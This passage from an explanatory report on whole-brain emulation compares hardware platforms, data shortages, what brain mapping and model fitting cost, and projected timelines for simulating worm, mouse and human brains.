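Neuromorphic products carry similar risks, since IBM and Sparxity have turned toward AI. But new markets could keep these chips in production. Peddie reports that Sparxity claims large gains in solving sparse systems of equations, in which most coefficients are zero. Aimone reports that a method for neuromorphic hardware solves these systems about as fast as standard algorithms.

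### The argument that data matters more

Zanichelli and colleagues call brain models "severely data-constrained" and consider this a more fundamental limit than hardware. The clearest example is the roundworm, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring diagram researchers have had since 1986. Schons (2025) writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a laptop can run even an insect-sized brain. Yet critics still see no convincing digital worm, and faster chips would not fix that.

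Recordings of neural activity are scarce for most animals. Schons estimates that the best single-cell recordings cover about 80 percent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish and half in a roundworm, but only 2 percent in a mouse, 1 percent in a fruit fly and almost none in a human. Feng's group, which built the largest simulation, also calls the shortage of recordings a key challenge.

Mapping a brain's wiring can cost more than a supercomputer. At the current cost of over $1,000 per neuron, mapping all 75 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost at least $75 billion, while Zanichelli's group puts a typical top supercomputer at $600 million. AI could sharply reduce the cost of mapping, since one new system reportedly made proofreading 84 times faster. Imaging a human brain within ten years would still take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

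The argument is strongest for point neurons, because existing supercomputers can already hold a human-sized network of them. If an emulation needed 300 compartments per neuron, hardware would also be a serious limit, because running it in real time would take about 55 times LineShine's benchmark speed, even at perfect efficiency.

### What fitting a model would cost

Faster machines can help make up for missing data by testing many versions of a model against existing measurements. RIKEN is using Fugaku this way to fit human, marmoset and mouse brain models to brain scans and other data. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general estimate of how much computation fitting takes, because it depends on the model, the data and the method.

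An example gives a sense of scale. A genetic algorithm tries many sets of parameters, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. With 100 sets in each of 100 rounds, and ten seconds of biological time per run, it has to simulate 100,000 seconds:

| Machine | Model | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Four IPUs | Cortical microcircuit | 1.2 hours |
| One RTX 4090 | Cortical microcircuit | 7.5 hours |
| SpiNNaker | Cortical microcircuit | 28 hours |
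| BrainScaleS-1 | Reduced microcircuit | 28 hours, including set-up |
| Fugaku | Detailed mouse cortex | 37 days |
| 14,012 GPUs | Digital Brain | 75 days |

The Digital Brain search would take 25 million GPU-hours, or $25 million at an assumed $1 per GPU-hour. Ten thousand runs are also far too few to fit millions of synapses individually, though they might be enough to fit a few dozen parameters, such as the average connection strengths between populations.

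Set-up can take longer than the simulations. If the IPUs had to spend 130 seconds rebuilding their lookup table for every run, the search would take 15 days. The 100 runs in each round are independent, so 100 ordinary GPUs could do them at the same time, which makes many cheap machines more useful for this kind of fitting than one very fast one.

Another method calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters together. AI developers train neural networks this way, and it suits models with far more parameters. It requires equations without abrupt jumps, or approximations of the jumps at each spike. Jaxley, a simulator that uses this method, runs on GPUs and Google's TPUs, which gives AI accelerators another advantage.

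Fitting cannot fully replace measurements, because very different parameters can produce the same recorded activity. Zanichelli's group therefore wants more experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and record how the rest respond. A fast simulator could help choose the most informative experiments, but researchers would still have to run them.

### Igarashi's projections

*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (Igarashi, 2025) estimates when whole-brain simulations at the level of individual cells will become feasible. The projections extend trends in supercomputers, cell-type classification, wiring maps and large-scale recordings of activity, so they assume that progress continues in all four areas. The table compares them with the median answers from *What are memories made of?*, a survey that asked neuroscientists when the first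 whole brain emulation of each species would exist.

| Brain | Igarashi: cellular-level simulation | Survey: emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | not included | 2045 |
| Mouse | around 2034 | 2065 |
| Marmoset | around 2044 | not included |
| Human | probably after 2044 | 2125 |

Two recent runs seem to be ahead of Igarashi's schedule, but neither meets the projection's standard if that standard includes wiring and activity data for the whole brain. The detailed mouse cortex model, which ran on Fugaku in 2025 with Igarashi listed as an author (University of Electro-Communications, 2025), had only about an eighth of a mouse's neurons and used simplified ion channels. CerebroSim matched the human neuron count in 2026, but with random wiring and point neurons.

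In 2019, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* made an earlier forecast about computing power alone, predicting that the exascale supercomputers of the 2020s would be able to run realistic spiking simulations of the whole human brain. CerebroSim matches that forecast in number of neurons but not in realism. So far, computing power has matched the forecasts more closely than brain data has.

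The survey also suggests that neuroscientists don't see hardware as the main obstacle. The median respondent doesn't expect an emulated roundworm until 2045, even though it would need very little computing power.

### Which choice suits which project

GPUs or ordinary processors are the right choice while it is unknown how much biological detail the simulation needs. A machine built to speed up spike delivery would lose most of its value if the neurons turned out to need hundreds of compartments. Renting hardware instead of buying it further limits the loss from a wrong choice. Only large supercomputers and GPU clusters have been shown to have enough memory for a network the size of the human brain.

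A dedicated chip makes more sense than an AI accelerator for a fixed model that has to run for years. SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2 suit spiking networks that control robots in real time on little power. BrainScaleS-2 suits long learning experiments in small networks, if its circuits can reproduce the neurons and the learning rule.

An emulation project should wait before designing its own chip. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first testing which biological details matter in worms, zebrafish and flies. A chip would be a reasonable investment once a model had passed those tests, its equations had stayed the same for several years, and expected savings exceeded the cost of design and software.

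Until then, a project can avoid committing to one platform by describing point-neuron models in PyNN, which works with NEST, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. Zanichelli's group also proposes stress tests of the largest neuromorphic machines. An inexpensive start would be to run the cortical microcircuit on SpiNNaker2 and measure the power at the wall socket.
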